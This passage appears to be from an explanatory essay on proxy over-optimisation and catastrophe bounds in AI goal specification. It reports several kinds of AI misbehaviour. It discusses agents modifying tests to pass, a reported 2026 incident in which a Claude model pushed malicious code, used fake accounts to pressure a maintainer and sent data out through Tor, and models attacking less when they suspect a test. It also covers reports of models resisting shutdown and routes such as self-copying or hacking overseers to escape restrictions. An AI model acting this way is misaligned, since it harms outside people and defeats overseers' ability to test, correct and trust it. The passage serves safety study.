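To prove the bound, Marklund and colleagues randomly sort the outcomes into a billion groups and suppose that only one group, also chosen at random, is attainable. With an uninformed proxy, the top-scoring outcome in that group is safe 1 per cent of the time. Raising this to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits of information about the group's rewards. The designer doesn't know which group will be attainable and can't learn about one group from another, so the proxy needs an average of 2.33 bits for each of the billion groups.

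Concentrating the information on fewer groups would not help. Guaranteeing that the top outcome is safe takes 6.64 bits per group, so doing this for half the groups and ignoring the rest would use an average of 3.32 bits per group across all groups.

In this special case the bound is also fairly close to what a designer would need. If the designer marks each of the first 69 billion outcomes as safe or unsafe, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of finding an attainable outcome marked safe. Because safe outcomes are rare, the list compresses to about 5.6 billion bits, or 0.7 gigabytes.

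### Which inputs make it prohibitive

The table shows how the minimum changes with each input.

| Safety threshold | Primordial term | Highest attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 291 bytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 0.29 gigabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1 in a billion | 1.1 gigabytes |
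| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 0.026 gigabytes |

Attainability has by far the strongest effect on the requirement. Making every outcome a thousand times harder to attain multiplies it by a thousand, while making the primordial term 10,000 times smaller only roughly quadruples it.

Whether 0.3 gigabytes is too much for the designer to convey depends on the method. A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit, so the designer would need over 2.3 billion comparisons, about 23,000 times as many as Gao and colleagues used in their main experiments. But developers also train language models on far more than 0.3 gigabytes of human writing, some of which is about what people want.

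For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest a much larger figure, millions or billions of terabytes, because specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, about seven bits can pick out a safe one, however many terabytes its logs take up. With a threshold of 0.5, D would reach one terabyte only if the primordial term were about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Good outcomes may be extremely rare among all possible arrangements of matter, but most of the detail in a log doesn't affect whether an outcome is good.

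### Rewards that carry over between outcomes

The theorem's least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes. If they were, two futures for the energy grid that differ by one character in one log would have unrelated values, so a designer who judged one would learn nothing about the value of the other.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and extend the theorem by sorting outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, so an agent that learns the reward of one outcome knows the reward of every outcome in that cell. The rewards of different cells are independent. The bound keeps the same form, with the attainability of a cell replacing that of an outcome.

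Cells are usually easier to attain than single outcomes, which lowers the bound, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would still be very large. In a deterministic environment, if the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is exactly as attainable as each outcome in it.

That condition fails when outcomes include details that nobody cares about and the agent can't control. Suppose every outcome includes a record of 30 coin tosses. No agent can produce a particular sequence more than about once in a billion attempts, even if it controls everything else. If outcomes that differ only in the tosses are grouped into the same cell, the attainability of a cell is close to 1, and the bound falls from about 2.5 billion bits to about 2.3 bits.

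The formula uses the highest attainability, so a single easily attained kind of outcome removes the large multiplier. For example, an agent can nearly always switch itself off. A designer who asks it to do so gets roughly the contemporary value, which is safe but useless. Kovarik already exempts such trivial goals from the weak version.

The bound is prohibitive for useful goals in two situations: when good outcomes are astronomically rare, and when there is a vast number of different kinds of outcome, all usually out of reach, whose values reveal nothing about each other. The second doesn't describe human values well, because someone who knows that people dislike being poisoned can apply that knowledge in a place nobody has ever seen. But such generalisation fails in some cases, and an agent that maximises a proxy will tend to end up in those cases. Marklund and colleagues leave partial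 generalisation of this kind to future work.

### The other assumptions

The theorem also requires that the outcomes an agent can reach be unrelated to what people value. But people have made many bad outcomes harder to reach, for instance by locking up dangerous pathogens, so the reachable outcomes should be better than a random selection. The theorem in effect assumes that safeguards don't constrain the agent, much as the fourth step of the informal argument does. This assumption is reasonable for an agent of unlimited ability, but less so for a weaker one.

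Another assumption is full maximisation, meaning that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove separately that a more limited agent can achieve more than the contemporary value. They also acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and deploy a system with frozen parameters. Such a system doesn't explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective, though it might behave as if it did.

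Finally, the theorem assumes that primordial value is low. In the special case, Marklund and colleagues stipulate that most policies lead to safe outcomes although most attainable outcomes are unsafe. The claim that optimising an arbitrary goal would be disastrous corresponds to the second and third steps of the informal argument, so the theorem assumes those steps and makes the first more precise. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues call this kind of reference value problematic because it depends on non-obvious facts about what an agent pursuing an unrelated goal would achieve. They therefore replace it with orthogonal value.

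### A weaker result from weaker assumptions

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), reaches a more modest conclusion with fewer assumptions. He uses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to study goals that omit something people value. Their condition for unlimited loss can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get, and Neth objects that proxies can obviously fail in such a world.

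His alternative, which he calls Actual Balance, requires that some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Under these conditions, people end up worse off than they started if the system settles into a final state that maximises the proxy.

In his example, people care about happiness x and beauty y, and value is x + y. Limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, and neither attribute can fall below 0. A system that maximises happiness alone drives beauty to 0 and happiness to about 4.25, so value also ends at about 4.25. That is a loss if both attributes start at 3, which gives a value of 6, but a gain if both start at 2, which gives a value of 4, because Actual Balance doesn't hold in the second case.

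Actual Balance is plausible for many goals, and it requires only that people can rank states from better to worse. But it establishes only a break-even point, and passing that point need not be catastrophic. Whether it is depends on what the goal omits, since people could live without beauty but not without breathable air. The result also describes only the long run, as Neth stresses, so it doesn't show how much optimisation would take a system past break-even.

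### Whether an imperfect goal could be close enough

Sceptics focus on the quantities the informal argument leaves out. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists the gaps she sees in the usual argument for extinction risk, but says others may be able to fill some of them.

She argues that human values occupy a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and one person could reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI system's values fell inside that region, the resulting future should be no worse on average than one chosen by other people. Predicting catastrophe therefore requires showing that alignment errors will be too large, not just that they will exist, and nobody knows where that threshold lies.

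A future chosen by other people may be a low standard. AI Impacts, a research project Grace writes for, describes an argument that people who agree about good outcomes today might, with much more power, choose futures that others would consider catastrophic. It also lists two replies. The first is that people's values may turn out to be similar after extensive reflection. The second is that the argument applies to anything that empowers people, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous.

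Grace also expects the errors to be small if systems learn values from examples. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile because omitting a single component could ruin the future. Without boredom, for instance, the ideal future might repeat one perfect moment. Grace replies that this argument is about missing components and is weak evidence about small inaccuracies. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but an image generator trained on photographs almost never does. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its developers' goals, because its real values could be almost anything.

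Grace's argument from faces is convincing for systems that imitate people, which the theorem on consequentialist objectives doesn't cover, but much less so for systems that maximise a learned score. An image generator produces typical faces, much as a base policy produces typical answers. A maximiser would instead search for the image that a face detector scored highest. Marklund and colleagues cite 2015 work by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who found unrecognisable images that neural networks classified with high confidence. The proxy in the three-answer example fails in the same way.

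### Whether trained systems would maximise anything

Grace answers that developers may never build maximisers. A system can tend to produce some result without taking every opportunity to do so. She imagines a range of systems that control a room's temperature, from an ordinary thermostat to a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Many useful systems might be closer to the thermostat. A robot that tidied a house by following a huge number of if-then rules would not tend to look for strange new ways to tidy it.

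She thinks economic incentives could favour such systems. If maximisers cause trouble whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers will avoid them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Goals may also be too short-term to justify seizing power. A system that cares most about winning its current timed chess game shouldn't spend time gathering resources.

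This is the most serious objection to applying the theorem to real systems. Neth, citing work by Bales from 2025, calls it controversial to model AI systems as maximisers of a utility function. But the objection is partly a prediction about what companies will build. Developers can now reward a coding agent for passing tests, and Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of agents that modified the tests to improve their results. Those agents found a strategy that no one wanted, even though their search was limited. Grace accepts that customers' caution would also give less protection if the harm fell mainly on other people.

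Some of her other arguments concern whether AI could overpower humanity. She attributes human power mainly to shared knowledge and cooperation, and much less to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. She thinks a single system somewhat cleverer than a person would not become dangerous overnight, though she allows that many systems together might achieve much more. Every goal could still have a catastrophe point if she is right, because these arguments imply only that the point is harder to reach.

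In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answer Grace point by point. They argue that existing work already addresses her objections, or that slightly changing the argument for risk avoids them. They think current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic. Their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply from a much more pessimistic critic. An estimate this low is compatible with the weak version. Other optimists argue that developers have far more powerful ways to control an AI system than anyone has to control a person.

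Pope has also argued against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more powerful across many new areas and diverges from human values in the process. His essay on the subject won a $50,000 first prize in a 2023 contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. The remaining reply to the theorem is that people can correct a goal as they go along. That depends partly on whether Pope is right, because a sudden change would leave them little time to do so.

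### Goals that people can update

Marklund and colleagues prove their bound for a goal that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. They expect continual updating to reduce the burden, because the designer can give feedback while watching the agent, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may also learn from the environment what people want.

In the special case, suppose the designer can see which outcomes are attainable before choosing the goal. The designer looks at 128 of them and uses seven bits to tell the agent which one to pursue, choosing a safe one if there is one. At least one of the 128 is safe 72 per cent of the time, so the expected value is about 0.72, above the threshold of 0.5. A goal fixed in advance needed at least 2.33 billion bits to reach 0.5, because it had to cover environments that never arose.

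The seven-bit message works only if the designer can judge all 128 outcomes correctly before the agent acts. In the energy example, engineers would have to understand the consequences of software changes that a superintelligent agent proposed, including any changes to the simulator they use for checking. Updating by trial and error is easier, but people must be able to survive the mistakes, and the agent must accept correction. Neth warns that a system might not let people switch it off. He reports some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

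## What small failures reveal about catastrophic ones

People can correct a goal by trial and error only if survivable mistakes come before a catastrophic one. Kovarik asks whether developers could keep optimising until results start to worsen, put more effort into specifying the goal, and repeat. This strategy treats each turning point as a warning of the catastrophe point.

Small failures can help people prevent catastrophic ones only if the decline is visible and the gap between the harmful and catastrophic thresholds is wide enough that a system doesn't cross both in one step. The harm done in between must be reversible, and people must have time to find a remedy before the system goes further. The sycophantic GPT-4o update met most of these requirements, since OpenAI could reverse it within days, although the company's own tests had missed the decline.

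### When the warning comes too late

Adding a fourth answer to the three-answer example shows how the gap can vanish. Suppose this answer would cause a disaster if anyone acted on it. The base policy gives it once in a million draws, and the catastrophe point is where its share of the model's answers reaches 1 per cent. The three ordinary answers keep their original scores, so their average true value still peaks at λ ≈ 29 and returns to its starting level at λ ≈ 121. The catastrophe point depends on the fourth answer's proxy reward.

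| Proxy reward of the fourth answer | Catastrophe point (λ) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 152 | After the break-even point |
| 0.75 | 67 | Between the turning point and the break-even point |
| 1.00 | 23 | Before the turning point |

In the last row, the ordinary answers are still improving when the system reaches the catastrophe point. Sampling gives little protection, because at λ = 10 the fourth answer appears about once in 14,000 draws. A developer who read 1,000 answers would have a 93 per cent chance of missing it.

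Correcting the goal can also remove the warning. In the middle row, suppose the developer notices the decline just after λ = 29, traces it to the third answer and lowers that answer's score from 0.64 to 0.61. The average true value of the ordinary answers now has no turning point, so the developer continues. At λ ≈ 66 that average is 0.89, the highest so far, and the fourth answer appears in 1 per cent of draws. If the developer had stopped at λ = 29, the fourth answer would have appeared about once in 12,000 draws.

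A small failure gives useful warning when it has the same cause as the large one. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete goals, a recommender gradually uses up the attention that supports diversity and well-being, so an early loss is a smaller version of the final one. But in the four-answer example, the mild failure and the disaster come from separate scoring errors, so fixing one leaves the other in place.

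Repeated correction can also become a target. Kovarik and colleagues point out that continual reinforcement learning from human feedback amounts to maximising human approval over the long term. They consider such methods promising but no "silver bullet". Each round removes faults that people notice and leaves the ones they don't, so repeated rounds can favour faults that are hard to see. According to Wang and colleagues, large models that hack their reward tend to learn to look good under evaluation and rarely fail at the task completely.

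### Abrupt changes with capability

An early experiment suggests that behaviour can change suddenly as agents become more capable. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxies for them. Some gave the wrong weight to something that mattered, some measured a substitute for it, and one measured it over too small an area. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the available actions and the amount of noise in the observations.

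In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true reward depended on average commuting time, and the proxy on average speed. Agents with small networks merged normally, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road because merging would have slowed the larger number of cars already on the motorway.

A hypothetical example shows how leaving one car waiting can raise average speed, the proxy. If ten cars all travel at 25 metres per second after the merge, their average speed is 25. If one waits on the slip road and the other nine travel at 30, the average is 27, although the commuter in the waiting car never arrives.

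With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five, the researchers saw what they call a phase transition, a capability threshold at which behaviour changes in kind and true reward falls sharply. Results from weaker agents can therefore mislead, but we can't infer how often from this study, because the researchers chose the proxies to study such failures. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing them with a trusted policy, but each detector did poorly on at least one task.

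Later experiments give stronger evidence that true reward falls than that it falls suddenly. Laidlaw et al. and Karwowski et al. both saw it fall, but they varied how hard the agent optimised, not how capable it was. Gao et al. compared language models of two sizes and found that true reward began to fall at nearly the same point in both. This is some evidence against a sudden change, though a comparison of only two sizes could easily miss one.

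Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on the scale and on how close in size the tested models are. A sharp fall between two network sizes might be gradual across the sizes in between. But a developer whose next model is much larger than the last could still see a sudden fall from one to the other.

### A test in which newer models attacked less

More capable models don't always behave worse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

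Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the public would see such behaviour.

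AISI says that on the morning of 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all related evaluations. But the agent had already submitted the malicious code, so the outcome depended on that action being survivable and reversible.

When AISI replayed the scenario in simulation, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

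Measured attack rates could be misleading if models behave differently when they suspect a test. Suppose two models each attack in 2 per cent of runs when they suspect a test and in 20 per cent when they don't. If the older model suspects a test in 10 per cent of runs, its measured attack rate is 18.2 per cent. If the newer one suspects a test in 90 per cent of runs, its measured rate is 3.8 per cent. The measured rate has fallen by almost four-fifths, but the two models are equally dangerous when they don't suspect a test.

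Awareness could also have the opposite effect, since a model that believes its victims are simulated might attack more readily. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report on the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But this belief can't be the whole explanation, because telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

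Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model states that it is being tested. In separate tests, two other Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised an evaluation.

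The July test is a counterexample to any simple rule that harm rises with capability. It doesn't locate a turning point, because the newer models differed from Mythos 5 in training as well as ability, and AISI didn't measure how hard developers had optimised any of them. It also shows how a decline could go unnoticed if models learn to recognise when people are looking for it.

### How quickly a system might cross the gap

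METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This is the model's time horizon, and it is expressed as the time a skilled person would need for the task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's tasks, which largely involve software, double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

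Suppose, purely for illustration, that a proxy starts to do harm at one time horizon and becomes catastrophic at another that is r times as long. Successive models would cross the gap in

3.6 months × log₂(r)

A twofold gap would last 3.6 months, a tenfold gap about a year and a hundredfold gap about two years. If people needed a year to notice a failure, understand it and correct the goal, the gap would have to be at least tenfold. If evaluations took place every six months, the time horizon would grow 3.2-fold between them, so a gap narrower than that could fall entirely between two evaluations.

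These figures show only how little time there would be between the two thresholds if the gap were narrow. No one has shown that either threshold corresponds to a particular time horizon, and METR's estimate measures what models can do, not how much harm they cause or how hard anyone has optimised them towards a proxy. The trend also describes successive new models. A model already in use doesn't double its time horizon every few months, though new tools may extend what it can do.

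AI may also improve more slowly at the judgement needed to spot harm than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR's staff didn't find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But a developer who relies on AI reviewers to spot harm needs the reviewers' judgement to keep up with the systems they review, and fast progress on software tasks doesn't guarantee that.

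### What a model of extinction would have to contain

No one can safely test the catastrophe point by experiment, so a mathematical model might be a better way to study it. Kovarik and colleagues ask what such a model must contain to test the four-step argument that nearly every goal has a catastrophe point.

Their method is easiest to see in an example about a rocket. Alice points a rocket at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob replies that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. A crude model with a moving Moon might test Bob's argument, but a model in which the Moon stands still can't, however accurate it is otherwise. The model must include whatever the argument depends on, but the rest can be unrealistic.

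Applied to extinction, this gives five conditions. Kovarik and colleagues add a sixth, solvability, for models that are meant to support rigorous proofs.

| Condition | What the model needs | A model that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Someone built or chose it mainly to represent the phenomenon reasonably well | Chess as a metaphor for war between medieval kingdoms |
| Complex values | The things people care about are not basic building blocks | An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
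| Changeable world | The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue whose parts are inert |
| Extinction | Some outcomes represent the end of humanity | CoastRunners, where the worst event is a boat crash |
| Ways round restrictions | The agent has at least one of four routes described below | A model of the Earth built inside Minecraft |
| Solvability | Experts can find near-optimal strategies for each goal and prove that they are near-optimal | A simulation of the real world that runs on Newtonian physics |

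Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the four routes with a power-seeking robot that people have told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it. A model can represent this only if it contains other agents, or powerful processes such as markets, that respond flexibly, and the characters in the life-simulation game The Sims are too rigid. The robot could also copy its program to a nearby computer. A model that forbids copying, as a modified version of the programming game Core War might, cannot represent this.

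The robot could also rub out the chalk that marks its restriction. That is possible only if the restriction is a physical part of the world, whereas many thought experiments treat an agent's goal as if it existed outside the universe. Finally, the robot could discover something its designers didn't know, such as a way of "hacking" a human overseer. A simulator does not allow for this if the people who built it treat any use of a bug as illegitimate.

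When Kovarik and colleagues announced the paper in a post, a reader objected that literal extinction is an odd outcome to study, since it may depend on remote questions such as whether aliens would trade resources for human minds. Kovarik replied that the ideas don't depend on choosing extinction as the outcome. That is true of the method, but a milder definition of catastrophe makes the extinction condition easier to meet. For example, a simulator of an electricity grid can represent a continent-wide blackout but not the death of everyone.

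### Why such models may be impossible to solve

Each condition seems to make a model more complicated. None of the examples Kovarik and colleagues use to compare the other conditions is solvable in their sense. They conclude that assessing extinction risk rigorously in theory might be exceedingly difficult. Since experiments are ruled out as too dangerous, existing scientific methods could then fail to reveal the danger even if it is real.

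They present this as a possibility, and their argument doesn't prove it. The examples show that the conditions are distinct, but they don't rule out a solvable model that meets them all. Solvability is also a demanding standard. A theorem can sometimes establish what every successful strategy has in common without finding any of them, much as a chess player can know that a position is lost without knowing how the opponent will win.

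However, a model that is simple to describe may still be unsolvable. The rules of the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to their neighbours, take a few lines to write. They allow patterns to copy themselves, and self-copying is one of the four routes round restrictions. But mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can predict what every pattern will eventually do.

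Kovarik and colleagues also leave open the more practical approach of splitting the argument into parts and studying each with a manageable model. Small failures can contribute to this. In the July incident, Mythos 5 tried to get its code accepted by pressuring a human maintainer, a small instance of acting through other people. The incident is real evidence that a model will try this, but much weaker evidence that restrictions would fail, because AISI had switched on internet access itself and the attempt failed.

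### Kovarik's conjecture about simple models

Kovarik goes further in his posts, conjecturing that Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is false in any model that is easy to write down and at least somewhat accurate, though it may be true of the real world.

To state this precisely, Kovarik assigns each state of a model a real-world meaning. A state is extinction-level if it represents a situation in which everyone on Earth is dead. A goal encourages extinction if every outcome that scores above some level on that goal is extinction-level. The weak version of the law holds in a model if a large share of goals encourage extinction, although he doesn't define "large".

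Many standard models can't represent catastrophic over-optimisation because they contain no extinction-level states. In chess, for example, no position represents human extinction. Other models include such a state but make it easy to avoid. In a gridworld where stepping on a red button ends humanity, the designer can penalise that square. More generally, anyone who can define extinction within a model can add a penalty for it to the goal.

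In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, leaving an attribute out of the goal can be ruinous, but someone with the full list of attributes can avoid this by telling the system to raise whichever is lowest. In the recommender example, this brings all four attributes to 5, the best possible result. This is difficult to do in the real world because nobody has the full list.

Kovarik can construct a model in which the law holds. Each state is an endless string of digits, and one randomly chosen string stands for utopia while all others stand for extinction. Identifying the good string takes infinite effort, so nearly every goal a person could write would lead to extinction. But the model is not meant to be accurate, and it would look the same whether real alignment were easy or hard. The basic version of the theorem that Marklund and colleagues present in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*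 treats the values of different outcomes as unrelated, so a milder form of this objection applies to it too.

The conjecture is plausible for Kovarik's examples, but it depends on which goals are counted. In the recommender model, someone who knows the list of attributes can easily write a safe goal, but pursuing any goal that omits an attribute eventually sacrifices that attribute. Kovarik suggests counting the informative goals that humanity could specify if it made the task its main priority for five years. This standard is sensible for the real world, but he expects the law to fail in a simple model because almost any goal there, including a safe one, takes far less effort to specify.

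### What a missing proof is evidence of

Some people doubt the risk because they think researchers would have proved it or modelled it rigorously by now if it were real. Kovarik is sympathetic to this reasoning in general but thinks it fails for AI.

How much a missing proof matters depends on how likely a proof would be if the danger were real. Suppose someone is initially 50 per cent confident that the law holds. If researchers would have had a 90 per cent chance of proving a true law by now, and no chance of proving a false one, the absence of a proof should reduce that confidence to about 9 per cent. If their chance of proving a true law was only 2 per cent, confidence should fall only to 49.5 per cent. If Kovarik's conjecture is correct, the real situation is close to the second case, so the missing proof is weak evidence of safety.

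The lack of a proof that AI is dangerous is not evidence of danger either. Confidence in the danger doesn't rise above 50 per cent in either calculation, and it couldn't do so however hard the proof was to find. The difficulty of modelling the real world also makes it hard to prove that AI is safe, so the lack of that proof is equally uninformative. Anyone who believes in the danger still needs other grounds, and people could appeal to complexity to defend almost any alarming claim about a complicated system.

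Kovarik goes too far when he also infers that the scientific fields that build AI are fundamentally unqualified to judge its risks. His conjecture concerns rigorous proofs about simple models, and the alternatives he suggests, thought experiments and cautious extrapolation from well-chosen experiments, are open to researchers in those fields. They can also measure how far apart a proxy's mild and serious failures are in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and check whether the gap narrows as the systems improve.

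## Deciding how far to optimise

When a developer has to set a limit before experiments on weaker systems can show where the thresholds lie, the right method depends on what the developer knows. With true scores for a sample of answers, the developer can locate the point beyond which further optimisation lowers true value. With only a bound on the proxy's error, the developer can't locate that point but can limit how far true value falls. A developer who knows only how often the base policy causes disasters can limit how often an optimised version causes them.

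### With true scores on a sample

In this case the developer can calculate the average true score at each setting and choose the best one, as HedgeTune does for best-of-n. More preference data justifies further optimisation, though the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data. If the curves Gao and colleagues fitted are right, a developer who is unsure where the true score peaks loses little by stopping before that point.

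The sample can miss rare disasters, so the developer also needs a limit based on the base policy's safety record and should use the lower of the two limits.

### With a bound on the proxy's error

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on r, the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy:

true gain ÷ σ_true ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain ÷ σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under it. The χ² divergence is the average of (new probability ÷ base probability) under the new policy, minus 1. The square root is the most that a policy with that divergence could gain from the part of the proxy unrelated to true reward. Any remaining proxy gain must come from true reward.

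In the three-answer example, r is 0.88. The policy with the best guarantee gives the first answer 95 per cent of the time and the third 5 per cent. The formula guarantees this policy a true value of at least 0.834, and its actual value is 0.875. Exponential reweighting reaches a true value of only 0.862 at its turning point.

A χ² penalty is much harsher than a KL penalty on behaviour that was rare before training. Suppose training raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent. This adds about 0.16 nats to the KL divergence, well within a typical budget, but about 100,000 to the χ² divergence.

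The weak point is the correlation r, which the developer has to estimate from a sample. If the sample misses a rare catastrophic answer, the true correlation could be far lower than the estimate.

### Penalising actions or visited states

For an agent that takes many steps, the guarantee requires a penalty on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can provide a similar guarantee in general. Their simulation of a diabetes patient shows why. The proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the agent learns to give slightly less insulin each time. Each action stays close to what the base policy would do, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

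The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
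| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visited states made the most difference in glucose control, where it achieved 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. A χ² penalty on actions scored −74.8 there, so the gain came from penalising visited states, not from replacing KL with χ². In the pandemic simulation, the better penalty achieved only 11 per cent of the possible improvement.

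These scores use the best penalty strength for each method, which could only be found using the true reward. A developer without the true reward would have to rely on the theory's suggested strength, or on the finding that penalties on visited states worked over a wider range of strengths. Penalties on visited states are harder to apply, though, because nobody can calculate the divergence directly. The researchers estimated it from the output of a second network, trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's.

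The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but the distinction between them will matter more as developers train language models to use tools and hold long conversations. In the single-answer setting, χ² did slightly better than KL, scoring 16.94 against 16.81, while the base policy scored 16.37.

### Scoring pessimistically

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure error differently, by the proxy's average squared error ε² on the base policy's answers. Best-of-n can return an answer only if it appears among the n draws, so it raises any answer's probability by a factor of at most n. The average squared error on selected answers is therefore at most nε², and the proxy overestimates their quality by at most ε√n on average.

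Drawing more answers also makes it likelier that a good one is among them. Huang and colleagues balance the two effects and find that the best n is of the order of

(R × C × ln(R/ε) ÷ ε)^(2/3)

Here R is the range of the reward, and C measures how rarely the base policy produces the answers that a better policy would give. For example, C is 100 if the better policy always gives one answer that the base policy gives 1 per cent of the time. With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 280. Halving the error raises this to about 480. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so these figures show how n should scale and aren't settings to use.

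They also prove that in some cases the loss does grow in proportion to ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors. They warn that a developer may be unable to tell where over-optimisation begins, especially for an individual prompt.

An alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, discounts high scores on rare answers because an average squared error of ε² allows an error as large as ε/√p on an answer with probability p. If ε is 0.01, the score of a one-in-10,000 answer could be wrong by a full point.

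The method draws n answers and uses their scores to set a cut-off. Answers below the cut-off get a weight of zero, and each answer above it gets a weight of (score − cut-off)/β, where the developer chooses β. The cut-off makes the weights average one. The method then draws again and accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. No answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of roughly R/β, however large n is.

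Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, the pessimistic method achieves the best guarantee possible from the error bound, up to a constant factor. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while that of the pessimistic method did not fall.

The risk now is choosing β badly. In the three-answer example with a very large n, true value peaks at 0.878 when β is about 0.072, and drops below the base policy's 0.743 when β is less than about 0.0014. The recommended β is proportional to ε/√C. If the constant is 1 and the comparison is with always giving the first answer, the recommended β is about 0.15, which gives a true value of 0.807. This clearly improves on the base policy but achieves less than half of the possible gain.

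### With only a safety record

The n-fold limit also applies to catastrophes. Best-of-n can return a catastrophic answer only if it draws one. If the base policy produces such an answer with probability p, the chance of drawing at least one in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. With a base rate of one in a million and a tolerance of one in a thousand, any n up to 1,000 keeps the risk within that tolerance, even if the proxy scores catastrophic answers highest.

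A KL limit doesn't offer the same protection as a limit on n. Best-of-n at n = 1,000 is at most 5.91 nats from the base policy. Another policy at that distance could give an answer 48 per cent of the time even if the base policy gives it only once in a million samples.

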